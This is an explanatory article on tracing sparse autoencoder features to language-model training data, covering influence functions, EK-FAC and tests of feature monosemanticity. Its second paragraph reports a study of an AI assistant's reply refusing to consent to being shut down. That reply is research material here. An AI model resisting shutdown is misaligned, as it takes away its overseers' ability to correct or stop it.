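# Attributing training data to sparse autoencoder features in language models

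## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what does it mean to trace them to training data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, a property of text that a person can describe, such as negation or legal language. Training data attribution is a separate family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to something a model does. In a small literature, mostly preprints from late 2025 and 2026, researchers combine the two to look for either the training examples responsible for a feature or the features through which a training example affects the model's output.

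Combining sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with training data attribution can help identify what influential passages have in common. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. They searched part of the pretraining data of a 52-billion-parameter model for the passages that most raised the reply's probability. Among the top results were a scene with the spaceship computer Hal, a man close to death in a desert, and a quarrel between the body parts of a chronically ill person. Grosse and colleagues interpreted the common theme as a desire to go on living, but the method itself returned only scores for passages and the words in them. An SAE supplies candidate concepts, but it doesn't show where in the training data the model learned them.

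### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. We can picture this list, called the activation $x$, as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In other parts of the network, the model applies a simple non-linear function to each entry separately, and researchers call these entries neurons.

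Neurons in language models rarely seem to respond to only one thing, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept.

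A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small models. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. So a network can represent far more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. This causes interference, meaning that when one property is present, others look faintly present too. If each property occurs rarely, the interference does little harm, because two properties seldom occur together and a non-linear function can filter out the faint signals.

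Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to fit five properties of varying importance into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions cannot each line up with a separate neuron when there are only two neurons, so polysemantic neurons are unavoidable in a network like this. Superposition is a possible cause of polysemanticity, but the two are distinct. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks.

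If activations are sums of a few directions out of very many, it makes sense to try to recover those directions. The mathematics of compressed sensing gives some grounds for optimism, since a sparse vector can often be reconstructed from a lower-dimensional projection. SAEs are used to estimate the directions from data. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property that the network itself represents, but in work on SAEs it means a unit of the code that the SAE has learned. Researchers have to test whether a learned unit matches anything the network represents.

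### The autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), both published in autumn 2023, established the method for language models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer and decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*.

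An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into a code $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

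Feature $j$ has a detector, which is row $w_j$ of the encoder matrix, and a direction, which is column $d_j$ of the decoder matrix. To compute the feature's activation $f_j(x)$, the SAE multiplies $w_j$ by $x$, adds a bias and applies the function $\sigma$. The decoder then multiplies $d_j$ by this activation and adds the result to the reconstruction. Together, the features make up the dictionary.

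Training needs no labels. The SAE sees a large collection of activations and adjusts its weights to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises codes with many active features, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. Without any pressure towards sparsity, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, the SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything. The common versions apply the pressure in different ways, mostly through the choice of $\sigma$:

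- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) pushes small positive ones down as well.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise leaves it alone, with a penalty on the count of active features (the L0 norm).

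The L1 penalty shrinks the activations of features that should be on. It can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe, by halving a feature's encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder column. People training SAEs usually prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column $d_j$ at one. The size of a feature's activation therefore depends partly on convention, which matters for attribution. If one feature's activation moves by 0.3 and another's by 0.6, the comparison means little unless both decoder columns have the same length.

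In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on activations from one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. About 7% of the features were dead, meaning that they had not activated in 10 million tokens; without countermeasures, up to 90% were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. So a good deal of what the model uses is in the remainder $e = x - \hat{x}$, which no feature accounts for.

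A low loss does not show that an SAE has learned the right features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a separate feature to every point, but it would have no interesting structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, also distinguishes reconstructing activations from recovering their true structure. It cites a synthetic experiment with data built from 128 known directions, where a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions with 20 active features per input and 23.4% with 50. Researchers have no such set of known directions for a language model, so they need separate tests of whether a feature is monosemantic.

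### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example is impractical for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model alone. They were developed in statistics in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, ICML 2017) brought them into deep learning, and a 2023 preprint by Grosse and colleagues scaled them up to large language models.

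Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ its loss on training example $z$. Training on $N$ examples finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the parameters minimise $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$ depends on $\epsilon$, and since the slope at a minimum is zero,

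$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\theta^*$. Usually nobody cares about the parameters for their own sake. The interest is in some measurable quantity $\varphi(\theta)$, the query, which might be the loss on a test sentence or the log-probability of a reply. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the query is

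$$\mathcal{I}_\varphi(z) = -\nabla\varphi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

To predict what happens when someone adds a further copy of $z$, multiply by $\epsilon = 1/N$. For removing $z$, multiply by $-1/N$.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative gradient $-\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in parameter space that reduces the loss on $z$ fastest. The gradient is small if the model already predicts $z$ well. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training points, since the parameters move little in directions that would steeply raise the loss on those points and further in directions where the loss is flat. Finally, $\nabla\varphi$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the query.

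Leaving out the Hessian can make a harmful training example look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens, then estimated how each training image affected its prediction on a test image of a seven. Every training image of a seven appeared helpful when they left out $H^{-1}$, but many proved harmful when they included it because, as inputs to the model, they were quite unlike the test image.

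Papers use different sign conventions for influence. If $\varphi$ is a test loss, as in Koh and Liang's main formula, a helpful example has a negative influence because it lowers the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a helpful example has a positive influence. When $\varphi$ is the activation of a feature, the formula above gives a positive number if extra weight on the example raises the activation.

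Only one of the three factors depends on the query, so influence functions can be applied to SAEs by replacing the gradient of a loss with the gradient of a feature's activation and leaving the other two factors unchanged. For each query, one computes $\nabla\varphi^\top H^{-1}$ once and then takes its product with the gradient of each candidate example. Grosse and colleagues shared each example gradient among dozens of queries at a time, but a dictionary with millions of features has millions of possible queries.

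### Damping and EK-FAC

The derivation assumed that training reached a unique minimum, but large networks don't have one, and their developers stop training before reaching any minimum. The Hessian may then have zero eigenvalues, which leave it without an inverse, or negative ones, which make the formula meaningless. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, a related matrix that never has negative eigenvalues, and add a damping term $\lambda I$ to it before inverting. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty of an SAE.) Along a nearly flat direction with eigenvalue 0.0001, inversion without damping multiplies the pull of an example by 10,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is about 99.

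Damping also changes what the formula estimates. The damped formula approximates the effect of adjusting the trained network for one example while keeping its parameters and outputs close to their current values, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as a large reorganisation of the model's representations. Experiments are needed to determine how closely influence estimates for features agree with actual retraining.

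The remaining obstacle is the size of $G$, which would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces $G$ with an approximation that fits in memory. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the parameters of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons.

EK-FAC first ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the signal backpropagated to its output. EK-FAC treats these vectors as statistically independent, so the block becomes a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one containing the covariances of the inputs and the other those of the backpropagated signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two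 matrices of about a million entries each replace a block with a trillion.

The procedure so far is the same as in K-FAC, an older method that computes both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues of the block from the two small matrices. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces the eigenvalues with direct measurements of how much the gradients vary along each eigenvector. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, and inverting the block means dividing by these sums. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, the usual iterative method, which can need thousands of steps that each take as much compute as a gradient computation.

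The layer-by-layer approximation simplifies the calculation for SAE features. An SAE at layer 12 takes as input an activation computed by the layers up to 12. Later layers cannot affect the feature's activation on that text, so their part of $\nabla\varphi$ is zero. Because the approximation ignores curvature between layers, the calculation can leave out those later layers.

### An example with three numbers

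We can work through the formula by hand with a one-parameter model. If we fit a single number $\theta$ to the training data 1, 2 and 6 with the squared loss $L(z,\theta) = (\theta - z)^2$, the best fit is the mean, $\theta^* = 3$. The gradient for an example $z$ is $2(3 - z)$ and the Hessian is 2, so the influence of $z$ on the fitted mean is $-\frac{1}{2} \cdot 2(3 - z) = z - 3$.

For the number 6, the influence is 3. Removing it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, which gives a predicted change of $-1$, from 3 to 2. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The predicted change is too small because removing one of three numbers also removes a third of the curvature, while the formula treats the curvature as fixed. With a million training examples, this error would be about one part in a million, but other errors matter far more in neural networks.

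Now suppose that $\theta$ is also the model's whole activation, $x = \theta$, and that a trained SAE has a feature with encoder weight 2 and bias $-5$. The query is that feature's activation, $\varphi(\theta) = \max(0,\, 2\theta - 5)$. At $\theta = 3$ it equals 1 and its slope is 2, so each example's influence on the feature is twice its influence on the mean.

| Number removed | Influence on the mean | Predicted mean | True mean | Influence on the feature | Predicted activation | True activation |
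|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3.67 | 4 | −4 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 3.33 | 3.5 | −2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

For the mean, the formula gets the direction and ranking of the changes right, but each predicted change is two thirds of the true one. For the feature, there is a new error in the last row. The straight-line estimate continues past the point where the feature switches off, so it predicts an activation of $-1$, which a ReLU cannot produce.

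The same kink also causes errors when the feature is off. If the bias is $-7$ instead, the feature is off at $\theta = 3$ and the slope is zero, so the formula assigns every training example an influence of zero. Yet removing the 1 would move the mean to 4 and switch the feature on, with an activation of 1. Using the value before the ReLU, $2\theta - 7$, as the query avoids this problem because its slope is nonzero everywhere. TopK and JumpReLU features also have zero slope when they are off, and their activations can jump when they switch on, which the slope can't predict.

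### Three questions that are easy to confuse

In the example, removing a training example changed $\theta$, but we computed the feature from the changed $\theta$ with the same SAE weight and bias, 2 and $-5$. In practice, the SAE is also separate from the language model. Researchers train the language model first, then freeze it and train the SAE on the activations the model produces when run on text. This text is often different from the text used to train the model.

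"Tracing a feature to training data" can therefore mean several things.

| Question | What the data trained | What stays fixed | Quantity of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data shaped the SAE's dictionary? | The SAE | The language model | The features' directions |
| Which data made the model activate a feature? | The language model | The SAE | The feature's activation on a given text |
| Which features carry a training example's effect on a prediction? | The language model | The SAE | A loss or probability, divided among features |

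The dictionary depends on the texts run through the frozen model to train the SAE. In the three-number example, these texts help explain why the feature has a weight of 2 and a bias of $-5$. The numbers 1, 2 and 6 explain those values only indirectly, through the activations they led the model to produce. A concept that is rare in the SAE's training text may get no feature, even if the model represents it well. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which specialised data sampling helped SAEs capture rare concepts. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, and an attribution method that relies on the dictionary cannot identify that concept.

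The model's own training explains why it activates a feature. For an active ReLU or JumpReLU feature, the query gradient is simply $\nabla\varphi = (\partial x/\partial\theta)^\top w_j$, the detector row passed back through the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a preprint of work that Anthropic first put online in 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only text, but some of the features also responded to images of the same concepts. The link between those features and images must therefore come from the model and its training data, not from the SAE's training data.

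A frozen SAE also limits which counterfactuals make sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a random invertible transformation to a model's word embeddings, then undoing it in the following weights, produces a model with identical behaviour but entirely different coordinates. They say the residual stream can be transformed in the same way. A model retrained from scratch may therefore represent the same concept along a different direction, which the old SAE would not detect. Influence functions avoid this problem by considering only tiny changes to the existing model, but the problem complicates any attempt to check their estimates by retraining.

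A feature's top-activating examples are the texts in some corpus on which its activation is highest. Researchers usually look at them first when guessing what the feature means. They show which texts activate the feature in the finished model, but these can differ from the training documents that shaped it. The model may never have trained on a top-activating text, and a training document can strongly influence a feature that is barely active on that document.

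In the last of the three questions, the query is a prediction and the features are intermediate steps. If we add a second feature, $\max(0,\, 4 - \theta)$, to the three-number example and let the model's prediction be the sum of the two activations, the influence of the number 6 on the prediction is 3. This total is the sum of 6 through the first feature, which has a slope of 2, and $-3$ through the second, which has a slope of $-1$. An ordinary attribution score would report only the total and hide that the two contributions have opposite signs. The contributions add up exactly in this example because the prediction depends only on the two features. A real SAE leaves the remainder $e$ out of its reconstruction, and the training example also changes parameters in the layers after the SAE, so part of its effect on a prediction can bypass the features.

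## How is it tested whether a feature stands for one concept?

Dividing a training example's influence among features is only useful if we know what the features stand for. If an example influenced the model through a feature that responded to both legal language and bread recipes, we still couldn't tell what the model had learned from it. Researchers therefore give each feature a short description, called a label, and check it against texts on which the feature is active and texts on which it is inactive. Some also change the feature's activation and measure the effect on the model's output.

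Tests based on the input texts score a feature and its label together, so a low score can mean that the feature is polysemantic or that it is monosemantic but poorly labeled.

### Rating the texts that activate a feature

The simplest test is to have people read texts and judge whether the feature's label fits. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025), raters judged labels on a four-point scale: unrelated to the text, vaguely related to it, present in it but incomplete, or a description of the tokens on which the feature was active. They rated 81 labels using 700 texts, at least five per label, and each label's score was the average of its ratings.

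A high average shows that the label fits the texts the raters saw, but small samples can easily miss a second concept. Suppose a feature responds to something unrelated in a tenth of the texts that activate it. If a rater reads five of those texts, chosen at random, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of the five is an unrelated one.

Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the rater, which allowed much larger samples. For each feature, they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the feature's label matched each text, using a fixed rubric, and they plotted the ratings against activation strength. The first four features they describe respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The strongest activations all received high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations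 weakened. The researchers chose features with straightforward interpretations to make the automatic ratings more reliable, so these results don't describe a typical feature.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" measures specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. It reports that sensitivity, meaning that the feature is reliably active when the concept is present, is harder to measure. A feature that is active on only one in ten mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge can still have perfect specificity, because the test only samples text where the feature is active.

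### Predicting activations from a label

Automated explanation uses language models both to write explanations and to test them. In the original version, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons, GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron, with the activations marked, and writes a short explanation. Given only the explanation and some texts, it then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, and researchers call the procedure simulation.

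Simulation scores depend heavily on the choice of texts. Paulo and colleagues report that the usual practice was to combine the texts with the highest activations and some random ones, which reduces noise in the score but biases it towards strong activations. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* repeated the scoring on random text fragments alone, the scores were significantly lower, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. Part of the drop may come from sparsity, since a random fragment often contains little activation to predict.

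Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute and treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a label based on 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. To compare ways of writing labels, they scored more than 500 features on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts each. They took ten activating excerpts from each tenth of the activation range so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

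In detection, a scoring model reads the label and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in each excerpt are the ones on which the feature is active. A label that names the right words but ignores their context can score well in fuzzing and worse in detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Scoring one feature on 100 texts took about 20,000 input tokens with fuzzing, compared with almost 500,000 with token-by-token simulation.

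These experiments also showed a problem with writing labels from top-activating examples. Such labels were concise and good at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they failed to cover many texts that activated it weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range covered more of these texts but could be too broad. A test that uses only strong activations would not reveal this difference.

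*Sparse Transformer* (2026), a preprint about a language model trained to have sparse neurons, uses a similar design. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each neuron from its top-activating texts, then uses the description to sort 20 held-out examples, ten active and ten silent. The average score over 100 neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss; guessing gives 0.5. The active examples were skewed toward strong activations, so the test is lenient in the way that worried Paulo and colleagues. With 20 examples, a single neuron's score has a standard error of about 0.08, which is tolerable for an average over 100 neurons but too large to decide whether a particular neuron is monosemantic.

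### An example with counts

Suppose a corpus has a million passages and a feature is active on 100 of them, or 0.01%, roughly the rarity that Paulo and colleagues report for SAE features. The proposed label, "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", fits 32 passages, and the feature is active on 30 of these. The other 70 activating passages concern other landmarks.

If we use the label to predict when the feature is active, its precision is 94%, because 30 of the 32 passages it fits activate the feature. Its recall is 30%, because it fits 30 of the 100 activating passages. The broader label "landmarks and tourism" fits 5,000 passages, including 95 of the 100 that activate the feature. We can also calculate how each label would score on a detection test with 100 activating and 100 silent passages, assuming that the scoring model applies the labels perfectly.

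| Label | Passages that fit | Fit and activate the feature | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Golden Gate Bridge | 32 | 30 | 94% | 30% | 65% |
| Landmarks and tourism | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% | 95% | 97% |

The balanced test gives the broad label an almost perfect score, although the feature does not activate on 98% of the passages the label fits. These false positives are numerous in the corpus, but they make up only about 0.5% of the passages where the feature is inactive, so a random sample of 100 of those passages will usually contain none or one. To find them, the tester has to search specifically for passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

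The choice of activating passages matters just as much. If the ten strongest activations all mention the bridge and the tester uses only those, the narrow label's accuracy rises from 65% to 100%.

The terms for these measures depend on whether the label is used to predict the feature or the reverse. The label's recall of 30% is the share of activating passages that contain the concept, which Templeton and colleagues call the feature's specificity. The label's precision of 94% is the share of passages containing the concept that activate the feature, which is the feature's sensitivity.

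These numbers don't show whether the feature is monosemantic. The narrow label's row in the table would be the same if the 70 passages it misses were about bread rather than landmarks. Someone has to read those passages to find out whether they have anything in common with the bridge.

### Why features and labels fail to match

Templeton and colleagues' transit infrastructure feature is strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, but its weak activations include assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest that mismatches like this may occur because activation strength represents the model's confidence or how central an example is to the concept, because the label is slightly wrong, or because the SAE separated the concepts imperfectly.

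Interference between overlapping directions is another possible reason. The preprint *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures it for two features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[f_i(x)\,f_j(x)]$$

The first factor is how much the features' directions overlap, and the second depends on how often and how strongly the features are active together. The angles between directions in a dictionary are therefore not enough to identify the features at risk.

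Templeton and colleagues don't worry much about the weakest activations because the strongest ones affect the model most. Weak activations matter more in attribution if the query is a feature's activation on one chosen text. If the feature is only weakly active on that text, its label may be a poor guide to what the influence scores measure.

An SAE may use several features for what a person would call one concept, which is known as **feature splitting**. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. It used probes, which are classifiers fitted to labelled examples of a known concept. A $k$-sparse probe can use only $k$ SAE features, so comparing the results for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ shows whether a second feature helps. The second feature greatly improved the probe for words beginning with L, which indicates that the SAE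 had split that concept, but it made little difference for N.

The preprint *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the thresholds used in the current measure, which are based on the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. An additional feature counts as a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and a feature counts as representing a letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. The second threshold is generous enough that the feature in the Golden Gate example, which has an F1 of 0.45 for mentions of the bridge, would pass even though 70% of its activating passages are about something else.

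**Feature absorption.** Suppose one feature is active on words beginning with S and another on the word "short". Both apply to "short", but training penalizes an SAE for every active feature. The SAE can use one fewer feature by adding the "begins with S" direction to the "short" feature's decoder column and leaving the general feature off on that word. The general feature then appears to detect words beginning with S, with an unexplained exception for "short".

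To measure absorption, researchers fit a linear probe to find a letter's direction in the model's activations, then use a $k$-sparse probe to find the SAE features for that letter. They look for words on which those features fail and remove features one at a time to find the one that carries the spelling information instead. In *A is for Absorption*, wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, so making an SAE wider doesn't solve the problem.

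A test of specificity can't detect absorption, because every word that activates the general feature does begin with S. Absorption could also make feature-level attribution misleading. If a training example changed how the model represents words beginning with S, part of the effect would appear under the feature for "short", where researchers would be unlikely to look for it.

**Concepts on curves.** The preprint *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of concepts that lie on curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, rather than each having a direction of its own as we have assumed so far. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along one of these curves, for example from Wednesday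 to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and a feature's direction points at Monday. If its activation is the positive part of the cosine of the angle between that direction and each day, it is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and 0 on the other days. The label "Monday" fits the top-activating examples but not the weaker ones. Yet the feature isn't polysemantic in any meaningful sense, because it measures closeness to Monday.

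Bhalla and colleagues describe two clean ways an SAE can represent a manifold. A small fixed group of features can span the space that contains the manifold, or many features can tile it, each covering one stretch. They found that SAEs tend to mix the two, using many redundant features whose ranges partly overlap, and they call this dilution. In synthetic data with known manifolds and four active causes per input, the SAE captured the manifolds best when it also had about four active features.

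These results challenge the idea that a single feature is the right thing to label. Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpreting one direction alone can give a false meaning or none, and they look for groups of features that are active together. They also suggest that equally good tilings may help explain why SAEs with different random seeds learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that such SAEs shared only 30% of their features in one case. However, Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously, and it is unclear how much of a dictionary has this structure.

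### Good scores from untrained networks

Perhaps the most awkward result for automated explanation comes from untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models with random weights, some of which kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, which destroys any stable connection between tokens and activations.

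For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features and scored them by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

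Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network can have interpretable features because the structure comes from the text. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with a sparse $z$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of different directions with the same sparse coefficients $z$. An SAE could therefore recover features for individual words from a network that has done little more than pass them along. Toy experiments supported this explanation, but they also suggested that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

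One test of what kind of features the SAEs had learned measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. So the SAEs had learned different things from the two kinds of network, but the explanation scores did not reflect this. For example, a feature for the word "span" can get an excellent score even if it reveals nothing about what the model learned.

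This matters when someone traces a feature to the language model's training data. If an untrained network yields much the same feature, the training documents can't be why it exists. The tokeniser and the text used to train the SAE would be better explanations.

Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, considered Heap and colleagues' result valid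 but thought that the labelling pipeline partly explained it. This report is second-hand, though it fits with fuzzing being easy for a single-token feature. Even if the pipeline is partly responsible, that doesn't make the scores better evidence, since researchers use the same kind of pipeline to argue that their features are meaningful.

A related result comes from randomising part of the SAE instead of the language model. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at their random starting values performed comparably to fully trained ones at editing the model's behaviour and at sparse probing. Studies that interpret features therefore have good reason to include both kinds of random baseline.

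### Benchmarks in 2026

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes both automated explanation and tests based on known concepts. In Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), for example, a tester removes the features chosen for one concept and checks whether a probe for that concept gets worse while probes for other concepts do not. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether removing the features for a misleading cue stops a classifier from relying on that cue.

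*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited TPP, SCR and other measures. Chanin ran them repeatedly on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared their results with the truth for synthetic SAEs, and checked whether they could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. At their standard settings, TPP and SCR failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. The other measures were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. Small differences between SAEs on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that one has cleaner features.

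Some newer scores aim to measure monosemanticity more directly. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reviews several scores, including the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which compares how well a concept can be classified with particular features added or removed. This requires labelled concepts, so it can't reveal a second concept that nobody labelled. The preprint proposes a score based on how coherent a feature's activations are. It doesn't need a separate embedding model to judge similarity, and because it doesn't need concept labels either, it can be applied to a whole dictionary. However, a coherent set of activations could still correspond to a single token, as in the random networks.

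### What a feature does to the output

A feature can respond to one concept but affect the model's output in a different way. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

In intervention scoring, a researcher changes the feature's activation while the model writes, and a second model judges whether the proposed label is more likely given the resulting text than given ordinary output. Features with low fuzzing scores, which are based on the texts that activate a feature, tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features with a clear effect on the output would therefore look meaningless if judged only by the texts that activate them.

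We can also examine a feature through its weights. In the preprint *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a feature's detector with the model's token embeddings to find which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output weights to find which tokens it makes more likely. A feature passes their test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

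On the output side, about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. On the input side, many features passed in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the network. So an early feature may have a clear meaning as a token detector without promoting any recognisable group of tokens, and a late feature may do the reverse.

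Liu and Deng checked the output predictions by setting features to zero. They paired each feature that passed with one that failed but had a similar size and was active at the same position. Removing the passing feature had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

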